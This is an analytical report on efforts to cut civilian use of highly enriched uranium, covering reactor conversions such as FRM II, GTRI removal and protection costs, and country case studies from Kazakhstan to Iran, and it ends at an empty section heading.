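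### Germany's FRM II

FRM II, which the Technical University of Munich runs, is the only new civilian reactor of more than one megawatt in a Western country to use HEU since the conversion program began. At the 1995 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, eight European countries drafted a recommendation against building new civilian reactors that required HEU. Germany, which was planning FRM II, opposed it.

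The reactor's designers used silicide, the kind of fuel that let other operators give up HEU, but with uranium enriched to 93 percent. This allowed a very compact core but left no denser qualified fuel to switch to.

The 2003 operating license required conversion by the end of 2010 if a suitable fuel was available, and only to an enrichment below 50 percent. The new fuel would have needed almost twice as much uranium in the same space, and dispersed uranium-molybdenum looked promising. At the end of 2004, however, test plates of this fuel swelled and burst in reactors in the United States and Europe. The deadline passed with no qualified fuel, and improved plates also did badly in tests around 2013. Each round of testing takes four to six years, including design, manufacture, irradiation and examination, and depends on the results of the one before.

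The university then concentrated on monolithic fuel. In 2022, calculations showed that the foil could convert FRM II fully to LEU, and a year later the university chose it. Technical University of Munich's *Important fuel test for FRM II successful* (2025) reports that two plates, made with a new manufacturing process, survived tests in Belgium's BR2 under the conditions expected in FRM II. Two plates are a small sample, and the fuel is still not qualified as of 2026, but the university has applied for a license to convert.

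It expects the instruments to receive at most 10 percent fewer neutrons on average. It puts the cost in the low double-digit millions, which would be modest for such a reactor. The German federal government and Bavaria share the cost of the research, and Bavaria alone pays for the conversion.

The long delay had one benefit, since a conversion in 2010 would probably have left FRM II with fuel enriched to nearly 50 percent, which is still usable in a weapon. But the license was supposed to end the use of weapons-grade uranium, and its deadline depended on a new technology that was not ready in time. The reactor has now used weapons-grade uranium for more than two decades.

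### What operators lose and gain

An operator who converts a reactor usually has to accept somewhat fewer neutrons or compensate for the loss. The University of Missouri and Oak Ridge plan to compensate by running their reactors at higher power. The operator also has to prepare a new safety analysis, answer the regulator's questions and sometimes shut the reactor down for a period.

Operators of high-performance reactors worry most about the cost of the fuel. In 2016 the National Academies found no credible estimate of what the new plates would cost. One manufacturer's rough calculation assumed that 88 to 90 percent of the new fuel assemblies would pass inspection, the same rate as for HEU fuel. The committee thought this too optimistic because the manufacturing process is so different.

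Supply may become a problem as well. The United States makes uranium enriched to 19.75 percent by diluting surplus military HEU, and in 2015 an official expected the stock then in use to run out by about 2025, or 2033 if the government added more. Developers of new power reactors now want the same material. The Department of Energy has committed to finding 11.7 metric tons of HALEU from NNSA's stocks for its nuclear energy office, whose program supplies these companies.

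In return, an operator gets a fuel that exporters are willing to sell and, once its old HEU has been removed, less strict security requirements. The new fuel can also make a facility more useful. NNSA calls Kyoto's assembly the world's most flexible critical facility for testing HALEU, which matters to companies developing reactors. However, NNSA helped pay for the project and so has reason to praise it.

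### Medical isotopes

Hospitals use technetium-99m in millions of scans each year. It comes from molybdenum-99, which decays so quickly that nobody can build up a stock. Producers irradiate uranium targets in a reactor and extract the molybdenum. A producer may therefore need HEU for its targets even if its reactor runs on LEU fuel.

The density problem applies here too, since an LEU target contains about a fifth of the uranium-235 in an HEU target of the same uranium weight. Producers have to process more uranium to make the same amount of molybdenum. HEU production was cheaper, and its supporters claimed it also created less waste.

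The 1992 export law should have forced producers to switch, but in 2005 Canada asked for an exception. It wanted to avoid paying for a new LEU plant and warned of possible shortages. Congress responded with the Burr Amendment, which allowed HEU exports to isotope producers in Canada and Europe without requiring them to convert.

The US government then tried to change the price of molybdenum-99 by making incentive payments for production without HEU, and 14 countries promised to work toward ending the subsidies that kept older production cheap. South Africa's SAFARI-1 reactor, which had converted its fuel in 2008, began supporting LEU-based production. By the end of September 2025, according to the Department of Energy, every major global producer had converted or stopped. LEU targets already worked, so the main obstacle was financial, and governments could remove it faster than they could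 develop a new fuel for FRM II.

### Closing the reactor instead

Shutting down a reactor ends its need for HEU without requiring a new fuel or risking the loss of performance that can come with conversion. It also saves the cost of running the reactor. By the late 2000s, some nonproliferation specialists complained that decades of technical progress had done little to reduce the world's use of HEU. They wanted donors to offer incentives for closing reactors as well as converting them, and to help scientists share those that remained.

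Critics say that the programs favored conversion even for reactors that nobody needed. Germany's DIDO reactor offers some support for this, since it was converted in 2004 after years of planning and ran on LEU for only two years before it closed. From 2009 to 2014 the American program counted 17 closures and only nine conversions, but the National Academies found very few of the closures resulted from efforts to reduce HEU. Operators shut reactors because computer models had replaced the experiments, because the reactors had no work left, or to save money.

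Defenders of the program can reply that it depended on the cooperation of reactor operators. According to the National Academies, the program had to maintain reactor performance to win the support of operators and users. A director who suspected that the visiting Americans wanted to close the laboratory would have had little reason to show them its fuel records.

Some reactors also have no substitute. The Advanced Test Reactor in Idaho serves military, federal, university and industrial customers. GAO's *Advanced Test Reactor* (2026) describes it as one of a kind, although its age is making it harder to maintain. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *U.S. National Academies report on reducing the use of HEU* (2016) reports that the 2016 committee urged the government to plan for a future in which sources without HEU supply all the neutrons that civilian work requires.

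The defense is convincing for busy reactors but much less so for those with few users. Where only a handful of scientists needed neutrons, a donor could have paid for them to work at a better reactor elsewhere, much as remote access lets people use an AI model without holding its weights. That might have cost less than a new core, and it would not have required closing any reactor against its operator's wishes. Judging by the falling number of conversions, such an offer would probably have been most useful before 2009, while donors were still converting the easy cases.

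Closing a reactor still leaves the old fuel on site, so the National Academies' committee argued that a closed reactor should count toward the program's goal only after all the HEU has left.

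## How donors chose between removal, protection and treatment on site

In April 2009 President Obama announced an international effort to secure all the world's vulnerable nuclear material within four years. The Department of Energy did most of the American work. For nearly five years it shipped material out, supported down-blending, upgraded building security and converted reactors, all at the same time. GAO audited the results in 2015 and reported what each option had cost.

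### What the money bought

| Activity, April 2009 to December 2013 | Goal | Result | Spending (2014 dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HEU and plutonium removed or disposed of | 1,201 kg | 1,616 kg | $531 million |
| HEU down-blended in Russia | 2,700 kg | 4,900 kg | $70 million |
| Buildings with upgraded security | 43 | 32 | $49 million |
| Foreign reactors and isotope plants converted or closed | 34 | 23 | $5 million |

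All 32 buildings were at three sites in Russia, and upgrading them cost about $33 million, or roughly $1 million each. The other $16 million paid for work at Mexico's Salazar reactor and South Africa's Pelindaba site, which the goal did not cover. Of the 23 reactors and isotope plants, 16 had closed without converting, which helps explain why the department spent so little on them.

GTRI physically removed 1,581 of the 1,615.5 kilograms of HEU counted as removed. Operators in Kazakhstan and Argentina diluted the other 34.5 kilograms in their own countries, with GTRI's help. GTRI also claimed 1,240 kilograms diluted in Britain and 112 kilograms in Japan, but GAO did not count them. Britain had diluted almost all of its share before the effort began, GTRI could not date the Japanese work, and it was unclear whether GTRI had contributed much to either.

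In its latest official total, from May 2026, NNSA reported that it and its predecessors had removed, or confirmed the disposition of, more than 7,350 kilograms of HEU and plutonium since 1996. If that total includes the British and Japanese uranium, nearly a fifth of it is material whose disposition the United States only confirmed.

By the end of 2013 GTRI had cleared 26 countries and Taiwan of HEU, including 11 countries and Taiwan during the four-year effort. It counts a country as cleared when less than 1 kilogram of HEU remains there, an amount in the lowest of the IAEA's three protection categories.

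### Why the cost per kilogram misleads

Spending averaged about $329,000 for each kilogram removed or disposed of and about $14,000 for each kilogram down-blended in Russia. These averages cover different kinds of work, so the 23-fold difference is not a like-for-like cost comparison.

Russian plants diluted large amounts of uranium at sites that already handled it, and the American program's task was to verify the dilution. The removal budget, by contrast, had to cover site visits, casks, ships, trains and paperwork for each stock. GAO lists 56 removals from 25 countries and Taiwan, and 14 of them moved less than 5 kilograms. A regulator asks for much the same documents for 2 kilograms as for 100. About two-thirds of the removed material by weight was spent fuel, which needs heavy shielding.

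The average cost per kilogram removed also leaves out what operators in wealthy countries paid from their own funds. Weight is a poor measure of danger because it ignores enrichment and security. A kilogram in a Russian nuclear complex was probably harder to steal than a kilogram in a university reactor. A donor that chose projects only by the lowest cost per kilogram would have spent all its money in Russia and none on university reactors.

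The department expected removal to become more expensive. For 2014 through 2019 it planned to spend $517 million to remove or dispose of 1,029 kilograms, or about $502,000 a kilogram, about 50 percent more than before. The most likely reason is that GTRI had dealt with many of the easier stocks first. GTRI listed 2,259 kilograms that it wanted to deal with, but thought less than half of that was a realistic target.

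### What nobody had checked

Many of the remaining stocks came from the United States. A government inventory completed in June 2013 found more than 13,000 kilograms of American-supplied HEU still abroad, of which about 5,300 kilograms were eligible for return.

GAO identified 11 sites, four in Category I and seven in Category II, where no American team had checked security for at least 20 years. They held 2,261 kilograms of fresh HEU and 1,327 kilograms of irradiated HEU, a total more than twice what GTRI removed during the whole effort. The department replied that political difficulties had delayed or blocked some visits. GAO answered that it was not clear the department had asked to visit all the sites.

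Security at the sites that teams did visit was improving. Between April 2009 and March 2015 they assessed 43 sites and found that 32 met the international guidelines on the first visit, compared with about half of visits in earlier years. This is some evidence that protection in place can work, at least as measured against the guidelines. It is not evidence about the 11 unvisited sites, and a donor cannot sensibly weigh removal against protection at a site its experts last saw two decades ago.

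### A simple cost comparison

Protecting material in place costs money for upgrades and then for upkeep, and some chance of theft continues for as long as the material stays. Removal usually costs more at the start. It ends the risk at the original site but adds a small risk during transport and at the destination. Removal is worth its extra cost if:

chance of theft under protection − chance of theft with removal > (cost of removal − cost of protection) ÷ loss from a theft

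Both chances of theft cover the whole period the material would otherwise have stayed at the site. The chance with removal includes theft on the journey and at the new storage site.

A worked example can use the 13.5 kilograms that the United States removed from Venezuela in 2026 and the security costs of one reactor that GAO visited for its 2009 audit.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of removal | $4.4 million | 13.5 kg at the average of $329,000 per kg |
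| Cost of protection | $1.8 million | $760,000 already spent, $650,000 for more upgrades and $378,000 for several years of upkeep |
| Loss from a theft | $10 billion | assumption |

Removal costs $2.6 million more. If a theft would cause $10 billion in losses, removal is worth the extra cost when it cuts the total chance of theft over 20 years by at least about 0.026 percentage points, or about 1 in 75,000 a year.

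The $10 billion is an invented round number for the average loss over all thefts. A nuclear explosion in a large city would probably cost far more, but most thefts would not end in one. The example also applies the average removal cost to a small stock, although small stocks usually cost more per kilogram. It ignores inflation and the guards' wages, which the holder normally pays.

Only the weight used here comes from the Venezuelan fuel. That fuel held too little uranium-235 for a bomb, so the average loss from its theft would have been much smaller.

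The table below shows how far removal would have to reduce the chance of theft, in percentage points, to be justified under other assumptions. The lower row applies if a small removal costs five times the average.

| Cost of removal | Loss of $1 billion | Loss of $10 billion | Loss of $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4.4 million | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.003 |
| $22 million | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.02 |

Protection is much cheaper than removal if the risk of theft is left out. If the $378,000 covers five years of upkeep, or about $76,000 a year, the reactor's security spending would take about 35 years to equal the cost of removal. The case for removal therefore depends almost entirely on the risk of theft, and nobody can estimate the chance of theft at a reactor to within a few hundredths of a percentage point.

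Still, most of the thresholds are so low that a donor who took the danger seriously would want to remove nearly everything. Donors often chose otherwise, so they cannot usually have been deciding on cost. Cost was not among the factors that GAO describes GTRI using to rank stocks for removal.

### What GTRI looked at first

GTRI gave more weight to the material itself than to where it was. It first assessed how attractive the material was to a bomb-maker, then added up scores for the security of the site, the threat in the country and the location. In GAO's example, a stock in the most attractive class received the top priority, 1A, for any combined score from 0 to 6. A stock in the next class needed a score of at least 4 to be ranked 1B.

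Donors first considered whether anyone was still using the material. In March 2015 GTRI officials told GAO that their first priority was "excess" fresh HEU, meaning HEU its holder no longer needed. Their second priority was irradiated American fuel that was eligible for return. HEU that a reactor still needed had to wait until the reactor was converted, however badly the site scored.

A high ranking did not guarantee removal. In August 2010 GTRI gave top priority to 29 stocks. By January 2015 it had removed 18 of them, and the sites on the list still held more than 1,000 kilograms.

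### When removal was quicker than a new alarm system

Donors normally protected material until it could be removed, but in its 2009 audit GAO found two reactors where removal was quicker. Both governments had delayed American security upgrades until they settled other nuclear matters with Washington. By then, NNSA judged that designing and installing new systems would take too long, given the terrorist threat there. It skipped the upgrades and planned to return the HEU to the country that supplied it that same year.

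At another reactor, which already had American equipment, NNSA decided against further improvements because the fuel was due to leave for Russia seven months later. The fuel left on schedule in June 2009.

At these two reactors, the serious local threat was a reason to skip security upgrades that would have taken a year or more to build, although such a threat normally justifies stronger defenses. Skipping the upgrades was risky because a site that then lost its place in the shipping schedule would still hold its material without the added protection, and GTRI had a poor record of meeting its early deadlines. The choice made sense only where the casks, the route and the destination were nearly ready.

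Politicians could also speed up a removal. In fiscal year 2011 Congress gave GTRI $123 million (22 percent) less than the president had requested, according to a fact sheet from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group. NNSA officials said they would still remove the HEU from Ukraine and Mexico before the March 2012 nuclear security summit in Seoul, but the group warned that other work might be delayed.

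The group was campaigning for a larger budget, and it wrongly dated the end of Libya's HEU to 2004, although GAO lists a Libyan shipment in December 2009. But GAO's list supports the group's account of Ukraine and Mexico, whose last shipments both left in March 2012. A promise between presidents evidently protected those two removals from the cut. They would not have been protected if GTRI had worked down its list by risk alone.

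Ukraine also shows how a threat can change after the decision. One of its shipments, in December 2010, returned 25 kilograms of fresh HEU from Sevastopol, in Crimea, to Russia, which had supplied it. Russia seized Crimea a little over three years later. If the United States had instead paid for a vault in Sevastopol, Russia would have acquired both the vault and the uranium. Removal kept the uranium from thieves, as intended, but it would not have helped if the worry had been Russia.

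### Origin and the question of who would take it

About 80 percent of the material GTRI removed, by weight, went to Russia. The amounts in GAO's list add up to about 1,260 kilograms on the Russian route, about 257 kilograms on the route for "gap" material, and 64 kilograms on the route for American-supplied fuel. Poland returned 544 kilograms to Russia from its Maria reactor in seven shipments, more than a third of everything GTRI moved in the period.

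The imbalance reflects how ready the material was to move as much as how dangerous it was. Russia had agreed to take back the fuel it had supplied, and several countries in Eastern Europe had large stocks of it. But the United States had ruled out the return of some of its exports. The 2013 inventory listed 4,605 kilograms of irradiated American HEU that was not eligible for return, and GTRI had not worked out which of it was most important or where it might go.

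Very small stocks were sometimes diluted on site instead of removed. In June 2013 Argentina down-blended 1.5 kilograms of HEU with GTRI's help. GTRI then planned to have another 2 kilograms of spent HEU diluted in Argentina and 3 kilograms in Indonesia, which would clear both countries of HEU. GTRI did remove amounts smaller than 3 kilograms from Austria, Canada and Italy, but if a local laboratory can dilute the uranium safely, the holder needs no foreign recipient and no ship.

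### Russia: too much to move

Removal was never a realistic choice for most of Russia's HEU. At GTRI's average cost, removing all 617,000 kilograms would take about $200 billion. The average would surely fall at that scale, but no government had offered to store such a quantity. Russia also keeps much of its HEU for military purposes and would not have handed that over at any price.

American agencies therefore combined the other options. They paid for better security at the buildings that held the material and verified the down-blending of some HEU that Russia no longer wanted. They also tried to reduce the number of places that needed guarding. The Department of Defense helped ship Russian warheads from the field to central stores or dismantling plants. The Department of Energy spent $15 million over four years helping to consolidate nuclear material at two sites, but finished neither project.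 Its officials said Russia was not considering consolidation at the sites that interested them most.

Russia diluted 4,900 kilograms of HEU in this period. That was a large amount compared with GTRI's removals but less than 1 percent of Russia's stock, so the security of the buildings that held the rest mattered much more than the dilution.

This arrangement depended on Russia's continued consent. The Department of Energy had planned to support the dilution of another 5,200 kilograms by 2019 and to upgrade 11 more buildings. In December 2014 Russian officials ended the dilution program and cut back the rest of the cooperation. By then, American money had paid for upgrades at three of the 11 buildings. Russia said it would finish the other eight itself but made no promises about the quality of the work or when it would be done.

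The break with Moscow affected the options differently. Uranium that Russia had already diluted would have to be enriched again before anyone could use it in a bomb, while the value of an alarm system depends on Russian technicians continuing to repair it.

### One Kazakh reactor, two kinds of fuel

Kazakhstan made three different choices about its reactor fuel, so it is a useful case for seeing what drove such decisions. Its largest problem was the BN-350 reactor at Aktau, a port on the Caspian Sea. The Soviet Union built the reactor in the early 1970s to generate electricity, desalinate seawater and make weapons-grade plutonium. It closed in 1999, leaving behind unused fuel and a far larger quantity of spent fuel.

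The unused fuel weighed 2,900 kilograms and was enriched to 26 percent, so it contained about 750 kilograms of uranium-235, or 30 times the IAEA's significant quantity. Workers at Aktau sent it by rail across the country to the Ulba plant, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative. The plant had first received security upgrades so that it could store highly enriched uranium. Engineers then designed, licensed and installed equipment to dilute the fuel, and the IAEA monitored the material during the journey and the dilution.

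The project began in 2001, and Kazakhstan announced its success in October 2005. The Nuclear Threat Initiative and Kazatomprom, the Kazakh state nuclear company, each paid half of the cost, which was about $2 million, or less than $700 a kilogram. This figure comes from the Nuclear Threat Initiative's account of its own project and may leave out security work that other donors paid for. Even several times that cost would be very low, though. The equipment remained at Ulba for later use.

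The United States had emptied Ulba of HEU in 1994 partly because it doubted the plant's long-term security, but within about a decade the same plant had taken in nearly five times as much. By then Ulba had better security and IAEA inspections, and the new material was easier to handle because it was finished fuel without the toxic beryllium in much of the Sapphire uranium. Kazakhstan was also going to use the product, and the fuel would be HEU for only a limited time. A donor may reasonably trust a plant with dangerous material for a few years but not for decades.

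The spent fuel was a bigger problem because it contained about 3,000 kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium and 10,000 kilograms of highly enriched uranium (HEU), according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Spent fuel of the BN-350 reactor moved to secure storage* (2010). Some of that uranium may not have counted as HEU, which is enriched to at least 20 percent, because the reactor used fuel enriched to 17, 21 and 26 percent.

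The article *The Sum of All Fears* reports that the fuel held enough material for about 775 nuclear weapons. That is the number you get by allowing 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium per weapon, without adjusting for enrichment. Even if all the uranium were enriched to 26 percent, it would contain 2,600 kilograms of uranium-235, enough for about 100 weapons instead of 400. The plutonium was the greater danger, with enough for 375 weapons at 8 kilograms each.

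Some of the fuel had also lost much of its self-protection, the radiation that makes spent fuel dangerous to handle. Engineers solved this inexpensively by packing "hot" and "cool" assemblies together in large steel canisters, six to a canister, so that anyone trying to take the cool ones would also have to deal with the hot ones. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Mangyshlak Atomic Energy Combine* dates the end of this work to June 2001. Kazatomprom's announcement, published in the Kazakhstan Stock Exchange's *NAC Kazatomprom announced completion of packaging and transportation*, gives the number of packed containers as 479.

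The canisters made theft harder, but the fuel was still on the Caspian coast. The United States and Kazakhstan next moved it to Baikal-1, a storage facility on the former Semipalatinsk nuclear test site in the northeast. They used casks that served for both transport and storage, so nobody had to unload the fuel when it arrived. The Department of Energy asked Congress for $31.7 million in 2008 alone for 27 of these 100-metric-ton casks.

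Over 12 months, twelve trains carried the fuel 1,860 miles, and the last arrived in November 2010. Sandia Lab News' *Sandia security experts help Kazakhstan safely transport, store Soviet-era bomb materials* (2011) describes temperatures below zero and curious, drunken onlookers along the way. The new site is far more remote than Aktau, and the fuel is under IAEA inspection there. But Kazakhstan still has the plutonium and must guard it indefinitely, so the move protected the material in a better place but was not a removal in GTRI's sense.

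Shipping the fuel abroad would have been much harder. The 2004 agreement with Russia covers research reactors, and the BN-350 was a power reactor. The American proposal for gap material allowed for one metric ton of spent fuel in total, a small fraction of what was at Aktau. No published account explains why Kazakhstan kept the fuel, but the lack of a recipient is probably enough to explain the decision.

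**Research reactor fuel.** During the same years, Kazakhstan did send away spent fuel containing 73.7 kilograms of HEU from a research reactor at Alatau. According to World Nuclear News' *Kazakh HEU returned to Russia*, four trains took it to Russia under armed guard between December 2008 and May 2009. The holder and donor were the same as at Aktau, but the quantity was modest and an existing agreement provided a destination for the fuel.

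### Plutonium in a mountain

The plutonium at Semipalatinsk was not ready to load into casks. The Soviet Union had conducted nuclear tests in tunnels under Degelen Mountain and left the plutonium behind when it withdrew. The World (2013), an American radio program, reported that there were more than 400 pounds (about 180 kilograms) of it, more than 20 times the IAEA's significant quantity.

The first American response was an inexpensive effort to seal the tunnels. The Department of Defense began the three-year project in 1996, and it cost $6 million, according to VICE. Nobody made a definitive count of what remained inside.

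Concrete plugs did not keep scavengers out of the tunnels. Soon after September 2001, Kazakh scientists told American officials that scavengers, some with heavy mining equipment, had broken in, according to the Pulitzer Center, which funds journalism. The scavengers wanted copper wiring and old rails, but they might also have found plutonium. Hecker (2023), a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, saw the trenches that scavengers had dug at the test site. His Kazakh hosts told him they could not stop the digging and were not sure they had a legal right to. He then pressed the American, Russian and Kazakh governments to cooperate.

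Over the following years, the Americans, Russians and Kazakhs secretly secured the plutonium in place, finishing in October 2012. The Belfer Center's *New Report Reveals Details of U.S., Russian, Kazakh Collaboration* says the whole operation took 17 years and cost $150 million.

Removal would have meant mining contaminated tunnels for an unknown amount of plutonium, some of it embedded in metal, and then finding a country to accept the recovered material. Sealing the tunnels was more practical, but protection in place can fail even when guards make no mistakes. The early plugs were installed on the assumption that people would leave the mountain alone, but poor people with mining equipment later found a reason to dig there.

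Sealing about 180 kilograms of plutonium in place cost $150 million, or around $830,000 a kilogram, two and a half times GTRI's average for removal. But a weapon needs less plutonium than highly enriched uranium, and the IAEA's significant quantities allow for this difference. By that measure, sealing the plutonium cost about $7 million per significant quantity, while GTRI's removals cost at least $8 million.

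## Holders who refused, bargained or asked for something in return

Kazakhstan let foreign crews seal the tunnels at Degelen Mountain, and the plutonium stayed on its territory. A government that accepts a vault or an alarm system also keeps its material. If it later quarrels with the donor, it still has both the uranium and the improved security.

A government gives up more by agreeing to removal than by agreeing to protect the material in place. It loses an asset that few countries can make for themselves and a bargaining chip it can use only once. It may also lose status, since a stock of HEU marks a country as technically advanced and earns its officials attention from Washington. In return, the donor often offers things it can delay or withdraw, such as aid, sanctions relief or an invitation to a summit.

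Holders refuse more often than the public record shows. GAO reported in 2015 that some countries had kept American officials out of sites or declined to return vulnerable material during the four-year effort that began in 2009. GAO expected more resistance, including from major allies, but the details are classified.

### South Africa: yes to fences, no to giving up the uranium

South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons, dismantled them around 1990 and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. It kept the highly enriched uranium and stored it at Pelindaba, a nuclear site near Pretoria. Outside estimates put the stock at about 220 kilograms, roughly eight times the IAEA's significant quantity, with most of it weapons-grade.

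In November 2007 two groups of armed men attacked Pelindaba. One group got past an electrified fence, reached the emergency control center and shot a member of staff. The attackers spent about 45 minutes on the site and left without reaching the HEU. Nobody has publicly established what they wanted. South Africa at first turned down American help but later accepted it. According to GAO, the security upgrades were complete in January 2015.

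In August 2011 South Africa sent the United States spent fuel containing 6.3 kilograms of American-supplied HEU. But American journalists reported in 2015 that President Obama had written to President Jacob Zuma proposing that South Africa turn the HEU it had enriched itself into LEU with American help, and that Zuma had not agreed.

South Africa no longer has much practical use for its highly enriched uranium, because its reactor and its isotope producer have both switched to low-enriched uranium. Its officials have defended a right to process the country's own minerals and have objected to rules that bind only states without nuclear weapons. Diluting the uranium on site would have kept it in South Africa, so the government evidently wanted to keep it highly enriched, not just in the country.

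### Belarus: a pledge that lasted eight months

Belarus inherited Soviet highly enriched uranium (HEU) at Sosny, a research institute outside Minsk. In April 2010 President Alexander Lukashenko said publicly that he would not give it up under pressure. Two shipments that autumn nevertheless took about 85 kilograms to Russia, and in December his foreign minister and Secretary of State Hillary Clinton announced that Belarus would eliminate all its HEU by the 2012 nuclear security summit. Belarus expected technical help and a place at the summit in return.

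Less than three weeks after the announcement, Belarusian police broke up protests against Lukashenko's re-election and arrested hundreds of people, including opposition candidates. The United States imposed sanctions and widened them in August 2011. Belarus then suspended the removals, and it does not appear to have resumed them. Outside estimates of what remains range from about 80 kilograms to more than 200.

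Washington had imposed the sanctions over the arrests, not the uranium, and could hardly have ignored the arrests to protect a shipping schedule. But Belarus had few ways to retaliate other than halting the shipments. Removal in stages allowed it to stop halfway, which Kazakhstan could not do in 1994 because all its HEU from Ulba left within two days.

### Pakistan: a small stock and a large suspicion

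Pakistan held spent HEU fuel that the United States had supplied for a research reactor near Islamabad. The reactor switched to LEU in the early 1990s, so Pakistan no longer needed the old fuel. In 2007 its government agreed in principle to return it.

In May 2009 the American ambassador, Anne Patterson, reported in a cable that Pakistan was refusing to let American technicians visit. A Pakistani official had told the embassy that the local press would portray the removal as an American seizure of Pakistan's nuclear weapons. WikiLeaks published the cable in late 2010, and Pakistan's foreign ministry confirmed that it had refused to transfer the fuel.

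Pakistan has its own enrichment plants and, by outside estimates, several thousand kilograms of HEU for weapons, so the American fuel added almost nothing to its arsenal. Paying Pakistan what the fuel was worth would not have addressed the official's worry. Protection in place was easier to accept because Pakistan could take American money and training for nuclear security without foreigners being seen taking anything away.

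### Libya: seven casks beside a runway deal

Libya renounced its nuclear weapons program in December 2003. By November 2009 it had returned its fresh HEU to Russia, and only spent fuel containing a little over 5 kilograms of HEU was left. Technicians had loaded the fuel into seven casks at the Tajoura research center near Tripoli, and a Russian cargo plane arrived to collect it. Libya refused to release the casks, and the plane left empty.

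According to diplomatic cables that WikiLeaks later published, Saif al-Islam Gaddafi, the Libyan leader's son, told the American ambassador that Libya was fed up with how slowly the United States was delivering on its promises. He believed these included military equipment and closer relations. His father had also just been humiliated on a visit to New York, where local officials would not let him pitch his tent.

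The delay created a new danger because the casks were suitable for transport but not for long storage, and American experts warned that heat from the fuel could damage their seals within months. The packed casks also sat under light guard next to a loading crane. Libya released them in late December after a message from Clinton, having gained very little beyond a month of attention from senior American officials over 5 kilograms of HEU.

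A donor can reduce this kind of leverage by agreeing on terms before anyone loads a cask and by using casks that are also licensed for storage, as the United States and Kazakhstan did with the BN-350 fuel.

### Ukraine: uranium for a laboratory

In 1994 Ukraine agreed to send the Soviet warheads on its territory, including about 1,900 strategic ones, to Russia. In return, it received fuel for its power reactors, and the United States, Britain and Russia promised in the Budapest Memorandum to respect its borders. Ukraine kept the highly enriched uranium at its research institutes, however, and for years declined American requests to remove it.

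At the first nuclear security summit, in Washington in April 2010, President Viktor Yanukovych promised to give up all of Ukraine's highly enriched uranium before the next summit. About 234 kilograms went to Russia between May 2010 and March 2012. Roughly 75 kilograms of this came from the Kharkiv Institute of Physics and Technology, much of it fresh and enriched to a high level.

The Kharkiv scientists wanted something to work with after the HEU was gone. The United States supplied LEU fuel for Ukraine's reactors and promised Kharkiv a neutron source, in which an accelerator fires electrons at a target to release neutrons. A surrounding core of LEU multiplies the neutrons but cannot sustain a chain reaction by itself. The facility cost about $73 million, or some $312,000 for each kilogram of HEU that Ukraine gave up. That is nearly as much as the average cost of physically removing a kilogram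 under GTRI, so a donor that budgets only for removal may be covering half the total cost.

The facility was supposed to be ready by 2014 but was still not in regular operation when Russia invaded on February 24, 2022. The staff shut it down that day. Russian shelling hit the site in early March and several times afterward, destroying its power supply and damaging its cooling equipment. The IAEA reported no release of radioactivity.

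### Iran: what left in 2015

Iran differs from the other holders because it can enrich more uranium. GTRI removed uranium from countries that had no working enrichment plants and so could not replace it themselves. In Iran, removal reduces the stock only until the centrifuges replace it.

In October 2009, negotiators proposed that Iran send out about 1,200 kilograms of low-enriched uranium in exchange for fuel for a research reactor in Tehran that makes medical isotopes. Iran feared it would hand over the uranium and never get the fuel, so it asked for a simultaneous swap on its own soil. The plan failed, and a few months later Iran began enriching to 20 percent, saying it had to make the fuel itself.

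After that plan failed, the 2015 nuclear deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, capped Iran's stock at 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride (the compound that centrifuges process) enriched to 3.67 percent. In December 2015 a ship took more than 11 metric tons of low-enriched uranium from Iran to Russia. Iran received well over 100 tons of natural uranium in exchange, and the United States, the European Union and the United Nations lifted many sanctions the following month.

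The United States could undo its side of this bargain more easily than Iran could. President Trump withdrew in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, but Iran could not get back the uranium it had given up. It could enrich more, and it began exceeding the limits in 2019 and reached 60 percent enrichment in 2021.

### 440.9 kilograms that inspectors cannot find

Just before Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent. That stockpile contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities. Mint also reports an IAEA figure of 184.1 kilograms enriched to 20 percent.

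The IAEA thinks much of Iran's uranium enriched to 60 percent is in tunnels at Isfahan. According to CafeF's *Kho uranium làm giàu cao của Iran ở đâu*, a Vietnamese article from December 2026 that draws on AP and Reuters, satellite images showed a truck taking 18 blue containers into a tunnel there on June 9, 2025, four days before the first strikes. The agency suspects the containers held highly enriched uranium and puts the amount in the tunnels at more than 200 kilograms. Its director general, Rafael Grossi, calls this a best estimate because no inspector has seen the material since.

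Attempts to restore inspections failed. Iran suspended cooperation by law in July 2025, agreed on procedures with Grossi in Cairo that September, and canceled the agreement in November, according to *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت*, the Iranian news site Tabnak's version of the IAEA's latest report. The United States and Israel attacked again on February 28, 2026, starting a war that has not yet ended in a settlement.

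In the report, dated November 13, 2026, Grossi wrote that the IAEA could no longer rule out that someone had diverted the material, though this is not evidence that anyone did. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* adds that inspectors have lost track of 8,599.6 kilograms of lower-enriched uranium. The US State Department has offered $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work. Iran replied that the reward could tempt inspectors to gather intelligence for Washington.

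### Kazakhstan offers a destination

The lack of a recipient helped keep the BN-350 fuel in Kazakhstan and delayed the removal from Georgia for years, but Iran has had possible recipients. Russia took Iran's LEU in 2015, and officials have often mentioned Russia as a recipient since then. In May 2026 Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, told Grossi that his country was open to taking the stockpile if Washington and Tehran reached a deal, according to Dawn's *Kazakhstan open to taking Iran’s uranium stockpile, IAEA chief tells FT* (2026).

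The official Kazakh statement was more cautious. Akorda, the president's office, said Kazakhstan was ready to help "as a gesture of goodwill" once international agreements existed and the matter became practical. Kazakhstan hosts an IAEA-owned reserve of LEU at the Ulba plant, but The Times of Central Asia points out that nobody has authorized that facility to receive, store or dilute Iranian HEU.

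Ulba's engineers have diluted HEU before, but that was solid reactor fuel from inside Kazakhstan. Iran's stock is hexafluoride in cylinders that the strikes may have damaged, and Kazakhstan would need new licenses, equipment and transport plans before it could accept any. Kazakhstan's offer provided a destination for the uranium but did not oblige Iran to send it.

### The June memorandum: dilution on site

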